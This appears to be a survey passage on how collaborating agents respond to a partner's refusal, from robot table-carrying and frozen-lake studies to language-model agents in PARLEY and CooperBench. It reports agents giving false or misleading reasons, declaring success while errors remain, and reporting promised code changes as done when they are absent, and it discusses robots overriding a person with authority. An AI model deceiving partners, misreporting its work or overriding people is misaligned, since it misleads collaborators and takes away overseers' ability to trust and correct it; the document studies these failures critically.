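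Di Eugenio and colleagues distinguish the proposals in these conversations, which a partner could refuse, from "partner decidable options", which a person puts forward without knowing enough to commit to them. If Ana says she has a yellow sofa for $400, she may be waiting to hear whether Ben has a cheaper one. If he then mentions a green sofa for $350, he hasn't necessarily rejected hers.

People also often accept proposals without saying so. Di Eugenio and colleagues therefore found it more useful to track each person's commitments over several turns than to label single replies as acceptances or rejections.

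How much an agent can infer from silence depends on whether the medium allows interruptions. In Grosz and Sidner's examples, a listener who doesn't interrupt is implicitly agreeing to let the plan develop. In the furniture task, nobody could interrupt, so silence during a partner's turn was not evidence of agreement. The participants were also students fulfilling a course requirement, so they may have cared less about the outcome than people who had to live with the furniture.

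### What a useful rejection contains

A useful rejection identifies the disputed belief, gives the evidence for it and, where possible, offers an alternative. If Ana says "No, it's blocked", Ben knows that they disagree about the road, not about the parcels. If she adds that she saw a fallen tree there at eleven, he can check her belief against his own information. He may know that a crew cleared the tree at noon, in which case her news is out of date, and neither would discover this if she hadn't given her evidence.

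A player can sometimes help a partner more by suggesting an alternative than by explaining a refusal. Suppose Ana knows a farm track that always earns 9, and Ben has never heard of it. After a refusal, learning whether the north road is open raises Ben's expected payoff from 6 to about 7.4. If Ana also tells him about the track, it rises to about 9.3, because he can take the track instead of the south road when the north road is blocked.

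It is less clear how much evidence to give. Chu-Carroll and Carberry's program is designed to choose the smallest amount that will change the other person's mind. When it has a choice, it ranks evidence first by its confidence in it, then by whether it is new to the listener. If challenging the reasons for a mistaken belief will be enough, the program gives that priority over denying the belief itself.

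They tested these choices by asking ten students to judge the program's reply against four alternatives in each of five dialogues. On a scale from 1 to 5, the program's replies averaged between 3.0 and 3.9, and the alternatives between 2.4 and 3.0. In the dialogue where the program did worst, the student in the dialogue wrongly claimed that Dr Seltzer wasn't teaching a course, partly on the grounds that he was going on sabbatical. The program replied that Seltzer didn't have tenure and so wasn't going, and that the student was also wrong about Seltzer's field. The judges preferred two longer replies, one that corrected every mistake and one that gave more evidence, but they ranked the program's reply above a flat statement that Seltzer was teaching the course.

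But more evidence wasn't always better. In another dialogue, the judges ranked the reply that listed all the evidence second to last. They also rated the replies on paper, so the test can't show which reply would have changed a real student's mind.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry assume that collaborators are honest and don't hold back information to use later, but many of the language-model agents in *Trilemma* gave false or misleading reasons for avoiding a colleague. A partner who believes such a reason may fix a problem that doesn't exist and then get another refusal. Unlike a plain "no", evidence offers some protection, because Ben can check whether there is a tree across the road.

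## After a refusal, should an agent insist, explain or give way?

After a partner refuses, an agent can insist on its own plan, argue for it, or go along with what the partner wants. Insisting makes sense if the agent's plan is much better and the partner is likely to change its mind. Otherwise it wastes time, and it does more harm if the agent was wrong about the plan.

### The table-carrying robot

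In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) modelled this choice for a robot that helps a person carry a table out of a room. The robot can go out facing the door or facing the room. Facing the door is better because its sensors can then see the exit, but the person may not know this. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, each refuses the other's plan without speaking, and the table doesn't move.

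The robot doesn't know how the person will react to a disagreement, so it estimates two numbers:

- *adaptability*, or α, is the probability that the person switches to the robot's direction after the two have pulled against each other;
- *compliance*, or c, is the probability that the person switches after a spoken request, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise".

The model is a POMDP in which the robot can see the table's position but not the person's α and c. Each of these numbers can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the robot gives every combination a probability. At each step it observes what the person did and updates these probabilities. It then turns the table its own way, makes a request, or turns the table the person's way, depending on which has the highest expected payoff. The team earns 20 if the robot ends up facing the door and 15 if it faces the room, and every step of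 delay reduces the payoff by 10%.

### One refusal, worked through

Suppose the robot at first considers all five values of α equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that the person will switch. The person then keeps pulling the other way. Someone with adaptability α does this with probability 1 − α, so the robot multiplies the starting probability of each α by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

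| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that such a person refuses | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability after one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability after two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

The expected chance of a switch falls from 50% to 25% after one refusal and to 17% after two. If the robot treats compliance as unrelated to adaptability, it still estimates a 50% chance of compliance with a spoken request.

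To see what it should do next, suppose that one more attempt takes one step and that the robot gives way if the attempt fails. With a chance p of success, trying again earns

0.9 × [20p + 15(1 − p)] = 13.5 + 4.5p.

Giving way at once earns 15, so another attempt is worthwhile only if p, the chance that it works, is above 1/3. After one refusal, the estimate of p is 25% for pulling again, which is too low, but 50% for making a request, which is high enough. If the person ignores the request too, its estimate also falls to 25%, and the robot should give way.

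The full model looks further ahead and starts from probabilities that Nikolaidis and colleagues measured in earlier trials, where most people switched as soon as the robot spoke. In their simulations, the robot gave way to a person who resisted both its pulling and its request. Another simulated person resisted the pulling but followed the request. When the robot couldn't speak, it gave way to someone just as resistant to pulling, and the pair ended up with the worse arrangement.

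In pilot studies, people lost trust in a robot that never gave way, so the designers wanted one that sometimes would. But the model's payoffs don't include trust, and its robot gives way only because a standoff takes time.

### What people did

In the main experiment, 151 people watched videos of the robot online and clicked buttons to turn the table. The task nudged them towards the worse arrangement by making it look closer. Each person worked with one of three robots.

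| What the robot could do | People who switched to the better arrangement |
|---|---|
| Turn the table | 60% |
| Turn the table, or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Turn the table, or ask the person to turn it a particular way | 100% |

The robot that made requests did significantly better than both others, while the difference between 60% and 79% could be due to chance. The 100% includes people who switched after the first standoff and so never heard a request. People rated the robot that made requests about as trustworthy as the silent one, to within half a point on a five-point scale. The same test did not establish equivalence for the robot that said it knew the best way, but this does not show that trust fell.

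Nikolaidis and colleagues wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure. In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot said "I know the best way of doing the task" instead. This time 90% switched, which is not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust was about the same.

Many people doubted the claim. One commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". A person can follow a request for a specific action without believing anything about the robot. But the claim specifies no action and comes with no evidence, so the person has to take the robot's superior knowledge on trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a driving study in which people responded well to a car that said it was braking for an obstacle ahead, which they could see for themselves.

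The robot could have given a better reason, that its forward camera wouldn't be able to see the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing this kind of explanation but did not do so. Their experiment compared a clear request with an uninformative reason, so it gives no evidence that requests work better than good reasons.

A person's obedience doesn't show that the agent's request was right. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a simulated fire alarm, in which half the participants were willing to follow an emergency guide robot they had just watched navigate badly.

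### When the robot may be wrong

The table-carrying robot treats a refusal as evidence only about the person, not the table. This is reasonable only because its designers gave it the right answer. When Ana refuses to go north, Ben can infer that the road may be blocked, but in Ben's place this robot would infer only that Ana is stubborn.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies a team in which both partners make mistakes. A person steers a robot across a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery squares. Each partner can check only the neighbouring squares and sometimes misjudges them, and fog hides part of the lake from the person. The robot can carry out the person's move, block it, or make a different one, and it can explain itself when it blocks or overrides. The person can then accept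 or oppose what the robot did.

The robot starts out unsure how compliant the person is and learns by counting acceptances and refusals. For example, it might start as if it had already seen one of each. After one more acceptance and three more refusals, it would estimate the chance of compliance at 2/6, or 33%. It uses this estimate to simulate how the person would respond to each possible intervention.

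Two studies, with 30 and 28 people, found that team performance and people's preferences varied with the robot's style of intervening. The robot that adapted to each person improved the team's performance, and people trusted it more and were more willing to comply with it. But when someone opposes it, the robot still learns mainly how compliant that person is. If they oppose it because they have noticed a slippery square that it missed, a lower estimate of their compliance doesn't capture what they noticed.

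Explanations can also serve two aims, getting people to comply and helping them make better decisions. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) looked for the types of justification that do both. Compliance improves decisions only when the robot's recommendation is good, so a persuasive reason for following a bad recommendation makes the decision worse.

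### Agents that repeat themselves, and agents that cave in

Language-model agents make both mistakes, sometimes persisting after a clear rejection and sometimes dropping a correct answer because a partner disagrees. In PARLEY's 400 GPT-4o conversations, Hernandez and Wilson found 1,621 errors and sorted them into six types:

| Type | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | Misreading the symbols on a grid | 5.6% |
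| Spatial reasoning | Directing a partner into an obstacle shown on the map | 6.0% |
| Progress tracking | Losing track of what the pair has already tried | 15.1% |
| Feedback integration | Resubmitting an answer that the game has rejected | 21.2% |
| Verification | Declaring success while a difference remains | 34.7% |
| Grounding | Describing an object too vaguely for the partner to find it | 17.4% |

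Failing to use feedback was the error most strongly linked to losing. It occurred in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. Length may explain part of this gap. Failed conversations ran for the full 30 turns, while successful ones took 11 on average, so losing pairs had far more time to make this error.

One pair of agents had to arrange four symbols in the right order. They submitted C-B-E-F and learned that two symbols were wrong, tried another sequence with the same result, then submitted C-B-E-F again. In another task, the game reported one remaining difference, and both agents decided that the checking system was wrong. Like the rejected moves in Einstein Puzzles, these rejections came from the game itself and were reliable, so insisting could not help.

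A partner's objection is less reliable, but the agents sometimes abandoned a position, even a correct one, as soon as a partner disagreed. Hernandez and Wilson call this "excessive compliance". They base this on excerpts and don't count how often it happened.

They then added six "repair" instructions to both agents' prompts, including never to resubmit a failed answer, to state what each attempt was meant to test, and to change strategy after two failures. In 200 new conversations, the average success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. Success rates rose on every task, by 7 to 13 points, but only the overall gain was statistically significant.

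The agents received all six instructions together, so the experiment can't show which instructions helped. None of the instructions told an agent to keep a position that the evidence supports, so they deal with stubbornness more directly than with caving in. GPT-4o both played the games and identified the errors. It is an old model, released in 2024, and newer models may have different faults.

### Training an agent to turn down bad advice

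In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) tried to train agents to take good suggestions and resist bad ones. In one task, a classic logic puzzle, four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the group must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. If a partner suggests turning over the 8 as well, the agent should refuse, because nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

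During training, the model replies to a partner's suggestion. A program then calculates how likely the same reply would have been if the prompt had also stated that the suggestion would definitely not help. The training maximises

task reward − λ₁ × (difference from a reference model) − λ₂ × (difference from its own behaviour under the warning).

If the model agrees to turn over the 8 with probability 0.6 without the warning and 0.2 with it, agreeing adds ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1 to the last difference. If it turns over the 9 with probability 0.9 either way, that choice adds nothing. So the penalty discourages choices that depend on what the partner says, while the task reward keeps the model from ignoring its partner completely. A weight λ₂ of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the model was poor at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 it favoured consistency over solving the task.

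Nath and Krishnaswamy trained versions of Llama 3 8B in several ways and paired each with the same GPT-4o partner for 100 conversations per task. In one of the two tasks, the group works out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. The score for that task is the number of conclusions the group shares, out of a possible 37, multiplied by the fraction that are correct.

| Training method | Cards: accuracy | Blocks: score |
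|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5.97 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.81 | 7.37 |
| Learning from preferred replies (DPO) | 0.82 | 9.56 |
| Partner-aware training | 0.88 | 14.06 |

Standard reinforcement learning is the closest comparison, because the partner-aware method is the same procedure with an added penalty. The partner-aware method improves on it by a large margin in the block task and a smaller one in the card task. These scores measure task outcomes, not how many good suggestions the agent accepted or bad ones it refused. All the suggestions came from one fixed model, so an agent that learned this partner's habits might do worse with another.

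### Saying yes and not doing it

A partner may agree to do something and then not do it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if the program passes the tests for both features after a merging procedure combines their changes. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

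Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because a question went unanswered.

In one failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the job done, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't see the agent's copy. In another failure, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so both agents continued with assumptions that might not fit together.

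Khatua and colleagues recommend promises that a partner can check, such as a message that includes the changed lines of code. They also saw some successful agents settle disagreements by offering two complete ways to divide the work, so the partner only had to pick one. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicting edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. These findings come from comparing successful and failed attempts, so they don't prove that the habits caused the success. Being able to send messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate.

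Newer agents do much better. A May 2026 update on the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal partners who share code through Git, a version-control program | 51% |
| One agent does both features | 56% |
| A lead and a second agent, with a shared task list and notes | 61% |

Among the equal partners, 32% of pairs handed in identical code. The partners had copied each other's work until both had the same single feature and had lost the other. An agent can therefore give way too much, even when its partner never asked it to drop its own part of the job.

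In the arrangement with a lead, one agent combines both features and can settle any conflict between them. On a sample of about 50 tasks, removing the notes lowered the number passed from 31 to 15, and removing the task list instead lowered it to 20. There was no test without a lead, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having one agent in charge.

In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned agents' agreements into rules that a program enforces, such as a required review before anyone merges a change that affects others. They gave rules from earlier teams to new agents on a different project. The new agents' code passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the program also enforced them.

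On 47 CooperBench tasks with the same underlying model, pairs using the full system passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, while ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent. The system apparently removed the disadvantage of working in pairs, though a lead of two tasks isn't enough to conclude that pairs do better than one agent. The system also changes how agents choose their next action, so enforcement may not account for all of the improvement.

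### Choosing a response

After a refusal, an agent can ask for the reason, give evidence, offer an alternative or yield. The best choice depends mostly on what each agent knows.

| Response | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | The partner may know something the agent doesn't, and can answer in time | The partner has no useful reason, or never replies |
| Give evidence | The agent knows something the partner doesn't, and the partner can check it | The partner can't tell a good reason from an empty one |
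| Offer an alternative | Another plan avoids the likely objection, or the partner can't reveal its reason | The agent has guessed the objection wrongly |
| Yield | The plans are close in value, delay is costly, or the partner is better informed | A much better plan is lost |

In the table-carrying task, the best response to a refusal depends heavily on the agent's confidence in its own plan. Suppose the robot is only 70% sure that its way is the better one, worth 20 instead of 15. Giving way at once earns 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 = 16.5 on average. Getting its own way would earn 18.5 on average, but insisting takes a step, which reduces this to 0.9 × 18.5 = 16.65. Insisting would therefore gain almost nothing, even if the person were certain to switch. If the robot instead spends that step asking, and the answer settles which way is better, the pair earns 0.9 × 20 = 18.

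Asking is worth this much only if the partner has the missing information. The people in the experiment knew nothing about the robot's sensors, so the robot couldn't have learned from their reasons which way was better. It might have learned that they preferred the other way because it looked closer, and could then have answered that point instead of claiming to know best.

The difference in value between the two arrangements also matters. If they were worth 20 and 19, the robot should give way at once, because even if it persuaded its partner, it would earn only 18 after the delay. Repeating the same request makes sense mainly when the partner may not have heard or understood it.

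One message can often do two of these things. If Ben says "A crew cleared the tree at noon. Did you pass the road after that?", he gives Ana evidence and asks whether she has anything newer. If she does, he can drop his plan without further argument.

### When the partner has the final say

Sometimes the partner who refuses also has the authority to decide. Suppose Ben wants Ana to drive her van north, and their firm lets each driver judge whether a road is safe. Ben can tell her what he knows, suggest another route or ask what would change her mind. If she still refuses, he has to plan around her decision. He shouldn't give her a false reason, keep asking until she is too tired to argue, or arrange things so that she has no other road.

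This limit holds even though Ana and Ben share a payoff. Ben may be sure that overriding Ana would help them both, but he would be just as sure if he had made a mistake that only she could see. Her authority is useful in those cases, and she would lose it there if Ben could override her whenever he felt confident.

A designer can build this limit into the actions available to the agent. If the robot on the frozen lake only received a penalty for overriding the person, it would still override them when it expected a large enough gain. If overriding isn't among its available actions, it can't do so, however large the expected gain. The designer should also consider whether the agent can block the person. In the mazes, both agents had to agree to each move, so either could stop one. The table-carrying robot can also stop a move, since the table stays put while the robot pulls the other way.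 A robot that assists someone with the right to decide should be able to object without blocking them.

Compliance is also a poor measure of success here, because a robot that persuades everyone would score perfectly even if its plan were wrong. A better test would give the robot some good plans and some bad ones, then count how often people accept the good ones and reject the bad ones after hearing its argument.

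Ben can raise the subject again after Ana refuses if he has new information for her to consider. For example, he might learn an hour later that a crew has cleared the road.
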